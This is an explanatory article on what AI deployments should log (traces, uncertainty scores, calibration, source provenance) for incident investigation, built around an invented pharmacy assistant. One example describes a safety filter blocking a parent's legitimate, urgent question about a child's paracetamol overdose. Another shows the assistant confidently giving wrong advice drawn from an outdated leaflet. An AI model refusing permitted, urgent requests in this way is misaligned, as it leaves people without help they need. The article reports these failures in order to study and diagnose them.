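# Logging uncertainty, provenance and refusals in AI deployments: standards, privacy and incident investigation

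## What does an AI deployment log, and who writes the record?

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a software system writes automatically as it runs. Engineers have long used logs to find out why a program failed, and organisations that deploy AI systems keep them partly for the same reason. A language model can answer the same question differently if asked again, the company behind it may have replaced the model by then, and the person who asked often has no copy of the first reply. The log is therefore often the only record of a wrong answer or a refusal.

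Several organisations usually write parts of the record. The provider develops the model and puts it on the market. The deployer uses the model in its own work or service, and may connect it to databases and to tools that other companies operate. Each organisation can record only what passes through its own computers, and decides how much of that to keep.

### An invented example

The pharmacy chain and both requests in this example are invented. The chain's website has an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. The chain rents the language model from an outside provider, which also runs a safety filter on the model's replies. The chain is therefore the deployer. Its engineers wrote the harness, the code around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and usually writes the log. The harness can search a database of medicine leaflets that the chain maintains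 and call a stock-checking tool that another company operates.

In request A, a customer who takes lithium asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to toxic levels, so the assistant should warn the customer. But the search returns an outdated leaflet, still in the database, that lacks this warning, and the assistant replies with full confidence that the two medicines are safe together. It adds that the nearest branch has ibuprofen in stock.

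In request B, a parent learns that two people gave a child paracetamol on the same evening and asks how much would be an overdose at the child's weight. The question is legitimate and may be urgent. The safety filter classifies it as a request for help in harming someone and blocks the answer, so the parent sees a one-line apology instead.

### Events, traces, content and metadata

An event is one recorded change or action, such as a question arriving, a leaflet search or a blocked reply. A trace is the set of linked events that belong to one request, or to one run of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools). *Traces*, a guide from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared formats for monitoring software, describes giving each unit of work a "span" with a start time, an end time and an identifier. All spans in a trace carry the same trace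 identifier, and every span except the first also carries the identifier of its parent. A reader can use these details to rebuild the order and nesting of the steps, even when the spans come from machines in different data centres. This works only if each component passes the trace identifier to the next. If the pharmacy's harness omits it when calling the stock checker, the two companies' records will be hard to match.

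Content is the material that people and machines exchange: prompts, replies, leaflet text, reasoning text. Metadata describes the exchange, with times, versions, identifiers and counts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, call agent logs semi-structured because they mix the two. The logging framework fixes the form of the metadata, while the content is mostly free text that depends on the task. *AgentTrace* (2026), a proposed logging framework, expresses the step from event to record as a function:

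L(S : E : C) → R

S is the surface the event belongs to (cognitive, operational or contextual), E is the event's content, C is the metadata around it, and R is the structured record that results. For the leaflet search in request A, E would hold the search terms and the leaflet returned, and C would hold the time and the trace identifier.

Many logs have a C and almost no E. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a list of agreed field names for logging AI calls that is still in development, advises logging libraries to leave out instructions, user messages and model outputs unless a developer switches them on. It explains that the text is often sensitive and bulky, that regulation may restrict it, and that staff who monitor a system's performance should not always be able to read what its users wrote. For live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes,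 it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls, with only a reference to it in the trace. Search queries, retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls are also left out by default. If the pharmacy's engineers accept these defaults, the trace of request A will not contain the words "ibuprofen" or "lithium".

### One request, step by step

The table follows a request through the pharmacy's system. "Can record" is meant literally, since any of these parties may choose to keep less.

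| Step | Content | Metadata | Who can record it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | The question as typed, the answer as seen | Device, time, account | Customer; pharmacy in part |
| Application | Messages in the conversation | Session and customer identifiers | Pharmacy |
| Harness | The full prompt, including standing instructions | Trace identifier, prompt version, model settings | Pharmacy |
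| Retrieval | Search words, leaflet text | Database and document identifiers, relevance scores | Pharmacy |
| Model | Prompt received, reasoning text, draft reply | Model version, token counts, reason for stopping | Provider; pharmacy sees what the provider returns |
| Safety filter | The text it checked | Verdict, category, filter version | Provider; pharmacy sees what the provider returns |
| Tool | Arguments and result | Tool name, call identifier, error code | Pharmacy; tool operator for its own part |
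| Reply | The text on the screen | Time, status | Pharmacy; customer |

The first two content entries can differ from the third, even though they look almost the same. The customer types one sentence. The harness then builds a much longer prompt from the chain's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the leaflets, and the model receives only that prompt. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a fault at this step, found while testing a gateway that routes requests to several model providers. Two processes served the same session at once. Each read the conversation history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the second overwrote the first's work. Turns vanished from the model's input while the system reported success on every request. If the pharmacy's customer had mentioned lithium in one message and asked about ibuprofen in the next, the same fault could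 have removed the mention of lithium from the prompt. A record of only the typed messages would then make the model look careless. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends logging each component's inputs and outputs separately, which would show that the harness had dropped the message.

OpenTelemetry has a field for the documents that the retrieval step returns, and each entry should hold at least an identifier and a relevance score. That may be too little for request A, because a leaflet's identifier may not show which edition the search returned. The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds a hash of each source, a short fingerprint computed from the text, so a later reader can check whether the document on file is the one the system used.

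The pharmacy's computers then send the provider the whole prompt, including any leaflet text the harness pasted in. The provider cannot see the database behind it or the customer's screen. The pharmacy cannot see inside the model and depends on what the provider returns. Even the model's name takes two fields in the conventions, one for the model the application requested and one for the model that answered, such as "gpt-4" and the dated version "gpt-4-0613".

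Reasoning text is the most contested item in the table. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the provider may not share them. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide for the o3 and o4-mini generation of models, says that users get only a summary of the reasoning, for safety. A deployer of such a model has no raw reasoning to log. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves reasoning out because its form varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property questions, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. The recorder keeps the proposed action, any guardrail verdict, any human approval, the command as it ran and its effects. Ezell and colleagues want the reasoning kept because it can help distinguish faults in the system, in its surroundings and in the agent's own handling of a task,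 though they acknowledge that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. For request A, the leaflet text seems more useful than raw or summarised reasoning, because it shows an investigator that the warning was missing, which they could only guess from the reasoning alone.

The provider runs the safety filter in this example, though deployers also run their own. The provider could record the blocked text, the rule that fired and how close the decision was. The pharmacy receives much less detail. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows one real format, a stop reason of "refusal" with a policy category and a sentence of explanation.

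The stock checker's operator learns that someone asked about ibuprofen at one branch, but does not learn about the lithium. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a tool's operator sees only the traffic relevant to its own service, while the deployer can in principle see everything that enters or leaves the system, though it may choose not to collect it. Their "deployer" is whoever runs an AI system and serves it to users. When the model is rented, the pharmacy and the provider share that role, and each can see part of the traffic. The customer also holds a little evidence, such as account and browser settings, which Ezell and colleagues suggest developers could ask users to volunteer.

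### Where the logging code sits

Most of the table's entries are logged only if code inside the deployer's own system records them. Wang and colleagues found that most logging methods in the research literature build on the agent's own runtime or framework, where the code has direct access to prompts, tool calls and the links between them. A smaller group records activity from outside, where the system meets a tool, a gateway or the operating system. One of these, AgentSight, uses probes in the operating system's kernel and at the encryption library to observe model calls and their effects without changing the application. Outside methods can catch actions that the deployer's code never logged, but they usually cannot link those actions to a step in the agent's work, and only a few methods combine both approaches. A log written by the deployer's code is only as reliable as that code and the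 people who control it, which matters when an outsider has to rely on the log.

The same review found that the methods commonly record inputs, outputs and timings, but less often record reasoning, the permissions under which an agent acted, or the links between one agent or component and the next. A detailed log of the pharmacy's harness could therefore still fail to show how a stock check by another company fitted into the conversation.

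### What the record is for

Debugging requires detailed logs, but they don't need to be kept for long. An engineer who wants to know why the search ranks old leaflets above newer ones has to read the text of the queries and leaflets, but a sample of recent queries is usually enough, and test questions may work as well as real ones.

Monitoring for abuse can sometimes work without a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging service, which can delete a harmful message as soon as it appears without anyone keeping the chat. But such a monitor catches only what it can recognise immediately. Detecting a pattern spread over many requests or accounts requires some stored history, at least identifiers and verdicts.

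When logs are kept for legal compliance, the relevant law determines how much detail to record and how long to keep it, and may require deletion as well as retention. Much of the useful information concerns staff decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a trail that includes deployments, configuration changes, rollbacks and approved exceptions to controls, along with request metadata, which can contain hashes instead of the text. An auditor checking who approved the leaflet database for use needs such entries, possibly from years back, but doesn't need customers' questions.

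Investigation requires the most logging, because nobody knows in advance which request will matter. To replay request A, an investigator needs the complete prompt, the exact model version and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Harm may also appear late. A customer who takes ibuprofen with lithium for several weeks could fall ill after the debugging logs are gone. Chan and colleagues note that some effects, such as bias in an agent that hires staff, may become visible only after the agent has stopped running, so its logs would have to be kept beyond that point. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when an incident needs more work, and starting with a longer period where the stakes are high. Questions about medicines would presumably qualify for the longer period, but they are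 also among the questions customers would least like a company to keep, and more detailed logs would reduce their privacy further.

### What an ordinary software log misses

Conventional monitoring checks whether an operation finished. In OpenTelemetry, a span's default status means that the work completed without an error, so by that measure request A was a success. Pandey and Singh call such failures silent. The server returns HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, and every health check passes, but the result is wrong. They consider silent failures the most serious in the systems they studied, although only two of the five entries in their catalogue are silent. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a larger case, a single agent system in daily use. Its 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks kept passing during most of the incidents in the study. The best detector was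 a person looking at the product as a user would. The paper concedes that its finding about the tests is partly circular, because it collected incidents that the tests had missed, but it does not apply that caveat to its finding about the human observer.

Logs capture uncertainty poorly because a guess and a well-founded answer look the same in them, unless someone also logs a measure of confidence, such as the probabilities the model gave to its words. Provenance is hard to trace because the leaflet enters the prompt as more text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also found, in a survey of the field, that few logging formats keep retrieval, tool calls, memory and the final response in one record. Refusals are hard to spot because they count as completed responses. Anthropic's filter refusals arrive with the success code 200, and when the model itself declines, the refusal is ordinary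 text.

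## How can a log record how uncertain the system was?

The log can show how uncertain the model was in request A only if the harness stores a number with the answer when the model replies. Engineers can choose from several such numbers, which measure different things. The providers of many current models withhold the one that is easiest to collect.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the system's knowledge, and more information could reduce it. The uncertainty in Request A is epistemic because whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium has a settled answer, which a current leaflet would have supplied. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task itself. If a parent asks for a child's paracetamol dose without giving the child's weight, several doses fit the question, and even a better-trained model could not pick the right one.

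Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that ambiguity and missing knowledge call for different responses. Ambiguity is a reason to ask the user a question, while missing knowledge is a reason to search or hand the case to a person. A log with only one overall uncertainty score doesn't show which of these the system should have done.

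In theory the two can come apart cleanly. Imagine many versions of a model, each with slightly different parameters θ, all compatible with the same training data. For a question x and an answer y:

H(E[p(y | x, θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

H is entropy, a measure of how widely probability spreads over the possible answers, and E is the average over the versions. The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the term with H is the average uncertainty within each version, and I measures how much the versions' predictions differ, which represents epistemic uncertainty. But the pharmacy rents a single version, so I is zero and the formula attributes all the uncertainty to the task, even where the model lacks a fact. Lin and colleagues list workarounds, such as training several small variations on one model, but a deployer that rents its model can rarely use them. In practice,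 the signals a deployer can log mix epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty from the task.

### Log probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it gives every possible token a probability. The log probability is the logarithm of that number, so a token with probability 0.9 has a log probability of about −0.11 and one with probability 0.5 has −0.69. The sum of these values over a whole reply is the log probability of that exact text. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. Because every extra token lowers the product, engineers usually average the log probabilities instead, which here corresponds to a probability of 0.71 per token. Google Cloud documents a response field for this average, avgLogprobs, and describes it as a length-normalised score.

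Averaging token probabilities across a reply can hide the model's uncertainty about an important word. In a 200-token reply about taking lithium with ibuprofen, most tokens are grammar and politeness, and the model gives nearly all of them high probabilities. The choice between "safe" and "unsafe" may depend on a single token. If the harness can access token probabilities, it should therefore log them for each token, along with the most likely alternatives.

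A logged probability may describe only the model's choice of words. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt gives the two phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a reworded prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase changes, but the total for "urgent" is 0.60 both times. That total needs correcting before it can be read as the probability that the patient is urgent. In Dixon's illustration, a correction fitted to cases with known answers changes it to 0.51. Dixon tested the approach with two models, on market commentary and on simulations with known probabilities. Probabilities derived from the wording did better than the percentages the same models printed when asked. They were largely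 stable under paraphrase, but the order of the evidence affected them.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Another way is to put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing them word by word would exaggerate the disagreement, so a second model first groups the answers that mean the same. Semantic entropy then measures the spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

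Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers ask the lithium question ten times without any leaflet in the prompt. Six answers advise against the combination, three accept it if a doctor monitors the lithium level, and one calls it safe. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which sum to about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

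Semantic entropy can be calculated with different formulas. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives group probabilities from the model's token probabilities and gives every group equal weight, regardless of size. For group probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its formula gives 1.34. If a log entry holds only "semantic entropy: 0.90", the reader cannot compare that figure with anyone else's.

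The method works with any model that answers questions, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. The result also depends on the temperature, which deployers control less than they used to. Anthropic's reference page *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists an error for any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. OpenAI tells developers to leave the setting out of most GPT-6 requests. Software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports on his blog that, according to a notice from Google, the setting has no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash. In such cases, the harness can log only that it used the provider's fixed setting.

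Answers can also agree and still be wrong. If the outdated leaflet is put back into the prompt, the system may well answer all ten times that the combination is safe. The entropy would then drop from 0.90 to 0 because the system received a bad document. A log that recorded the entropy both with and without the leaflet would at least show that the leaflet had caused the agreement.

### Confidence stated in words

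The easiest signal to collect is the model's own rating of how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this rating matches the model's internal probabilities, using 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and two question-answering tasks. On the classification tasks, they compared the rating with the probability the model gave its chosen option.

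Average stated confidence and average internal probability were moderately correlated (0.48) across settings, each a combination of one task, model and prompt. For individual questions, the mean correlation was only 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The lower figure is the relevant one for a log, which records individual questions. It was low partly because the scores clustered. Smaller base models mostly gave a confidence of 8 or 10, and many instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, had both stated confidence and internal probabilities near the top of the scale. The instruction-tuned models were also more overconfident, with an average gap of 0.287 between stated confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.191 for the base models. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal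 probabilities.

The internal probabilities may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat them as a second imperfect measure, and a low correlation shows only that one measure can't replace the other. A harness that logs stated confidence should also log the exact question used to elicit it, since a change of wording can shift the scores.

### Flags for unfamiliar input

Besides assessing the answer, a deployer can compare the incoming question with the questions used to test the system. Deployers commonly convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measure the distance to the nearest test questions, and set a flag if that distance exceeds a limit. A low relevance score for the best-matching leaflet can serve as a rougher flag. Some logging standards list out-of-domain input as a separate trigger for a log entry.

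The flag would help with a question about a newly approved drug. It would probably stay off for request A, because ibuprofen and lithium are familiar medicines and the search found a leaflet that looked relevant.

### Checking calibration from logged outcomes

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the answers logged at 0.80, 80% should be correct. To check this, the pharmacy needs outcomes as well as scores. It could draw a random sample of logged answers, have pharmacists mark each one right or wrong without seeing its score, and then sort the answers by score. With invented results for 500 answers:

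| Average logged confidence | Answers checked | Right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 300 | 264 (88%) | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 105 (70%) | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 29 (58%) | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.07. The assistant is somewhat overconfident, mostly in the upper rows. The bottom row is weak evidence because it has only 50 answers, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The ECE also depends on the number of rows, so the log of the check should record that number.

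Semantic entropy must be converted into a probability before it can be used as a confidence score. If pharmacists found that 70% of the answers with an entropy near 0.90 were correct, the pharmacy could convert an entropy of 0.90 into a confidence of 0.70. It should then test the conversion on answers that it didn't use to create it.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE without helping to identify wrong answers. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and the harness logs 0.80 for every answer, the calibration is perfect, but right and wrong answers have the same score. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong),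 reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and lower is better.

How the pharmacy picks the sample matters at least as much as the formula. Customers complain about some wrong answers and never notice others, so a sample based only on complaints would be biased. If the harness holds back answers with low scores, pharmacists have to check those drafts too, or the log will contain outcomes only for answers with high scores. The pharmacy also has to repeat the check when the model version, prompt or leaflet database changes.

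### Runs of many steps

If an agent takes twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, and every step has to succeed, the whole run has about a 36% chance of success (0.95²⁰). A log can therefore show a high chance of success at every step of a run that will probably fail.

An agent's steps are seldom independent, because each one builds on those before it. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two steps each succeed half the time, so a logged confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both, and the product is 0.25. But if one coin toss decides both steps in the same direction, the run succeeds half the time, and if it decides them in opposite directions, the run never succeeds. For the twenty steps, the same reasoning gives a success rate between 0%, if every run contains exactly one failure, and 95%, if all the failures fall in the same runs. Multiplying the step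 scores can also give the wrong success rate when an agent notices a failed step and repeats it. The log should therefore record the outcome of the whole run, because it can't be worked out from the step scores.

Several groups measured in 2026 how well the known signals predict whether a whole run succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and operates a shop's or phone company's systems. It averaged token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence over each run. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. On the telecom tasks, stated confidence predicted success better than the token-based measures for GPT-4.1 and worse for Kimi-K2.5, though Kimi-K2.5 failed so few of these tasks that its figures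 are unreliable.

Bouchard and Chauhan made the broadest comparison in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), using five models from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3 and four sets of 50 to 200 tool-use tasks each. For each task, they recorded one main run and three more at a higher temperature, then tested how well each signal predicted whether the main run succeeded.

| Signal | Extra work per task | Mean AUROC |
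| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its run | One model call | 0.69 |
| Agreement on which actions to take | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three runs, six text comparisons | 0.60 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by a second model | Three runs, three model calls | 0.69 |

These averages overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they use the best variant of each signal for every combination of model and task set, which a deployer couldn't know in advance. Individual variants often did worse, especially those based on token probabilities. With Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging the sequence probabilities over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only one turn's value could give 0.23, much worse than chance. Of all 240 token-based results, 91 fell below 0.5. One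 form of the model's own verdict had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on one benchmark, but only 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. The samples were small, with a typical margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so the ranking in the table is approximate. The failures matter more to a deployer than the ranking, because they show that a signal that worked for one model and task can't be relied on for another.

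A detailed log can support a better confidence score than a simple average. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) stored the log probability of every token in every step and computed 48 statistics from them, such as how confidence changed from one step to the next. They then trained a simple statistical model on past successes and failures to combine these statistics into one score per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the ECE was 0.656 for stated confidence and 0.031 for the best version of their method, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The method mostly corrected the overall level of the scores and was only slightly better at telling good runs from bad ones. Both measures improved clearly on GPQA, a set of science questions, where the ECE fell from 0.454 to 0.102 and the AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706.

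A log should also attach each confidence score to its step and keep the scores separate. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the confidence an agent stated did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling the early and late steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

### Which APIs still return log probabilities

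The token-based methods need data that only the provider has. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the log probability settings from every request unless the reasoning effort is "none", meaning that the model answers without writing out intermediate steps. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so a deployer gets no log probabilities from either. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so the pharmacy could apparently still log token probabilities with them, but it would give up the reasoning that might improve the answers.

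Developers found the limits on log probabilities in the GPT-5 series by trial. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one tester got the log probabilities of the chosen tokens from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning off. Asking GPT-5.2 or 5.4 for two or more alternatives per token caused a server error, though another developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted a confidence signal for classification labels but received an empty list of log probabilities whenever the model had to answer in a fixed data format, which programs need for labels.

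Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had worked suddenly returned an error. J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug, and was told that it was intended and that log probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, got a similar answer about a newer Google interface. The reply to J_Kvt came before Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on October 13, 2026, and does not cover that model, so a deployer has to send a test request to find out whether it returns log probabilities.

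Anthropic has never offered log probabilities, according to an article on O'Reilly's website. This fits with the company's documentation for its service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which lists the log probability setting as ignored and the response field as always empty. A harness built for another provider would get a normal reply without the score, and no error message. Unless its engineers check for blanks, they may not notice for months that their logs contain no scores.

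According to the O'Reilly article, a likely reason for withholding log probabilities is that they help competitors with distillation, the training of a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. The article calls the restriction a policy choice, since the model computes the numbers anyway. Its statement that OpenAI provides no log probabilities for GPT-5 models is too strong, given the developers' tests. A deployer that needs log probabilities can record all of them by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on its own machines.

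The restriction also limits outside research. Zhang, Xiong and Wu could test only models that return log probabilities, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the token-based part of these studies on GPT-6 Astra. It is therefore an open question how well such scores would work for the strongest current models.

### What to store with a score

Without log probabilities, the pharmacy can still record the system's stated confidence, the groups that repeated answers fall into, the relevance scores of the leaflets and whether the input was flagged as unfamiliar. For an agent, it can also record which tools each repeated run called. It can later add what pharmacists decide about the answer. Which of these to use depends partly on timing. Stated confidence is available before the customer sees the reply. Repeated runs of an agent take too long for that, and they may repeat real actions, such as placing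 an order, unless they run in a test environment.

Whichever signal it picks, a bare number will mean little to an investigator who opens the log after a customer has fallen ill. Six fields would make it interpretable. Here they are for request A, with invented values, assuming that the harness sampled ten replies:

| Field | Entry for request A |
| --- | --- |
| Method | Semantic entropy, natural logarithm, groups weighted by size; ten replies to the full prompt with the leaflet; provider's fixed temperature; name and version of the grouping model |
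| Raw value | 0.00 nats, one group of ten; log probabilities not returned by provider |
| Model version | Name requested and dated version that answered |
| Calibration data | 500 replies marked by pharmacists, same model version, current leaflets only |
| Threshold | Above 0.50 nats, hold the reply for a pharmacist |
| Action taken | None; reply sent |

The raw value should include the size of each group, so that a later reader can recompute the entropy with another formula or apply a stricter threshold to old requests. A converted figure such as "95% confident" would leave out the evidence behind it and become outdated at the next calibration. The note about the missing log probabilities shows whether the provider doesn't supply them or the harness failed to store them.

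The threshold and the action show whether the score had any effect. In this entry the rule worked as written, and the system sent the reply because the score was low. The calibration field shows that pharmacists had checked the score only on answers drawn from current leaflets. Whoever wrote the rule had overlooked this gap, and the pharmacy had no evidence of how the score behaved on answers drawn from outdated ones.

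### Does a logged score give false assurance?

Request A is a good argument against logging scores at all. The assistant was wrong, but the logged score was 0.00 nats, the most reassuring value possible. A manager who sees such values on a dashboard may decide that pharmacists can stop spot checks. Bouchard and Chauhan warn that treating any of their signals as a safety gate, without testing it on the model and task in question, could create false assurance and let confident but wrong actions through. They computed all their scores after the runs had ended, so they also have no evidence that acting on a score during a run prevents harm.

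A cautious deployer might use the score only to add checks, sending highly uncertain answers to a pharmacist but never cancelling a check because uncertainty is low. This removes the worst danger, but the score can still pick the wrong answers for pharmacists to check. On the telecom tasks with gpt-4o-mini, Bouchard and Chauhan found that removing the runs with the lowest scores on one token-based measure left a worse set than removing runs at random.

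Still, they could discover this only because they had stored scores and outcomes together. A deployer that logs no scores still sends out confident wrong answers, and it cannot learn whether any available signal would have caught some of them. The objection is right about scores that nobody compares with outcomes, and these comparisons are easy to put off because they take up pharmacists' time. Until the pharmacy has made such a comparison, it should store the raw signals, write "none" in the calibration field, and keep the scores off the dashboard.

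## How can a log show where an answer came from?

The assistant's answer in request A drew on an outdated leaflet, which the uncertainty score did not reveal. An investigator would have to find the leaflet in the provenance record, the part of the log that lists the sources, model version and instructions used to produce an output. But "where the answer came from" can mean several things, and a log that doesn't distinguish between them can lead investigators to blame the wrong cause.

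### Retrieved, supplied, cited and used

Suppose the search for request A returned five leaflet passages, and the harness pasted the top three into the prompt to save space. The outdated leaflet ranked first, and the reply cited it. The current edition, which has the lithium warning, ranked fourth, so the prompt did not include it.

The harness can record the five passages the search retrieved, the three that entered the model's context (the text it received), and the one leaflet the reply cited. Here, the harness cut off the warning before it reached the model. If the harness records only the search results, an investigator will find the current leaflet among them and may conclude that the model received the warning and failed to use it.

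It is harder to establish what influenced the answer. The model may have relied on the outdated leaflet, or it may have answered from its training and cited the leaflet because it seemed to fit. Telling these apart requires knowing what the model would have answered without the leaflet, which a log of what happened cannot show.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* sorts provenance links by their origin. The harness records some as it runs, such as which prompt a model call used. Others come from the model's own output, such as its citations and the reasons in its reasoning text. The survey rates these the weakest. People or other models infer the rest afterwards, including whether a passage supports a claim and whether the passage affected the answer. Marking every link in the log with its origin makes it harder to mistake a model's citation for something the harness recorded.

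The survey concludes that deployers who must later explain an agent's actions would do better to spend money on the ability to replay runs, and on a fixed procedure for judging whether a source supports a claim, than on storing more detailed logs. Logging every token instead of every step would not show whether a source influenced an answer or supports it.

### What to record for each source

These are the fields for the outdated leaflet in request A, with invented values:

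| Field | Entry for request A | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | Leaflet 0417, ibuprofen tablets | Finding the document |
| Version or date | Edition 3, 2019 | Telling it from the current edition |
| Content hash | Fingerprint of the exact text | Checking that the copy on file is the one the system used |
| Passage | "Other medicines", full text, no mention of lithium | Reading what the model received |
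| Rank | First of five; entered the prompt | Seeing what the search preferred and what the harness dropped |
| Tool call | Identifier of the leaflet search | Finding the search words and the time |
| Trust label | Pharmacy's own database | Telling it from text that anyone could have written |

For the reply as a whole, the harness should also record the model version, the version of the system prompt (the pharmacy's standing instructions) and any items from the assistant's memory that entered the context. In request A, if version 14 of the system prompt restricted the model to the leaflets supplied, the model may have left out a warning it had learned in training, and the pharmacy's instruction would be part of the cause.

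The harness has to assign the trust label according to which tool returned the text. It cannot rely on the text itself, since anyone can put "Source: national medicines regulator" on a web page. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes labelling text as soon as a tool returns it, with one label for how far to trust the source and another for how sensitive the content is. A high trust label doesn't show that the text is current, though. The outdated leaflet would have had the highest one, because it came from the pharmacy's own database.

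If the assistant searched the web instead, many harnesses would log only the address of each page, and the text at that address can change. Suppose the publisher adds the lithium warning the day after request A. An investigator who follows the address will find a correct page and conclude that the model misread it. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for provenance records, notes that it is hard to state the provenance of anything that depends on changing data, such as a daily weather report. The W3C gives each version of its own documents a separate dated address, but most web pages don't have a separate address for each version.

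The page may also be inaccessible. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to collect 396,670 web pages that AI models had cited and obtained 58.3% of them. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites that block automated visitors, so the missing pages had not necessarily disappeared. These sites would also block an investigator's software. The harness should therefore store the passage itself, with the time of retrieval. A hash alone can prove that a page has changed, but cannot recover the earlier text.

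### Request A as a graph

PROV-DM offers a common vocabulary for linking these records. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document or a prompt. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the word is broader here than in "AI agent". Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended the vocabulary to prompts, model calls, tools and responses. Under their scheme, and leaving out the stock check, request A looks roughly like this, with PROV's relations in italics:

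- The reply *was generated by* the model call and *was attributed to* the assistant.
- The assistant *acted on behalf of* the pharmacy chain.
- The model call *used* the prompt and the dated model version.
- The prompt *was generated by* the harness's assembly step.
- The assembly step *used* the customer's question, version 14 of the system prompt and three leaflet passages, one of them from edition 3.
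- The list of passages *was generated by* the leaflet search, which *used* the search words and the database.
- The current leaflet *was derived from* edition 3, as a revision of it.

An investigator can follow the links from the reply back to edition 3, and the last link shows that a newer edition existed. The pharmacy can also follow the links forward from edition 3 to find every other reply whose prompt contained it, then warn the customers who received those replies.

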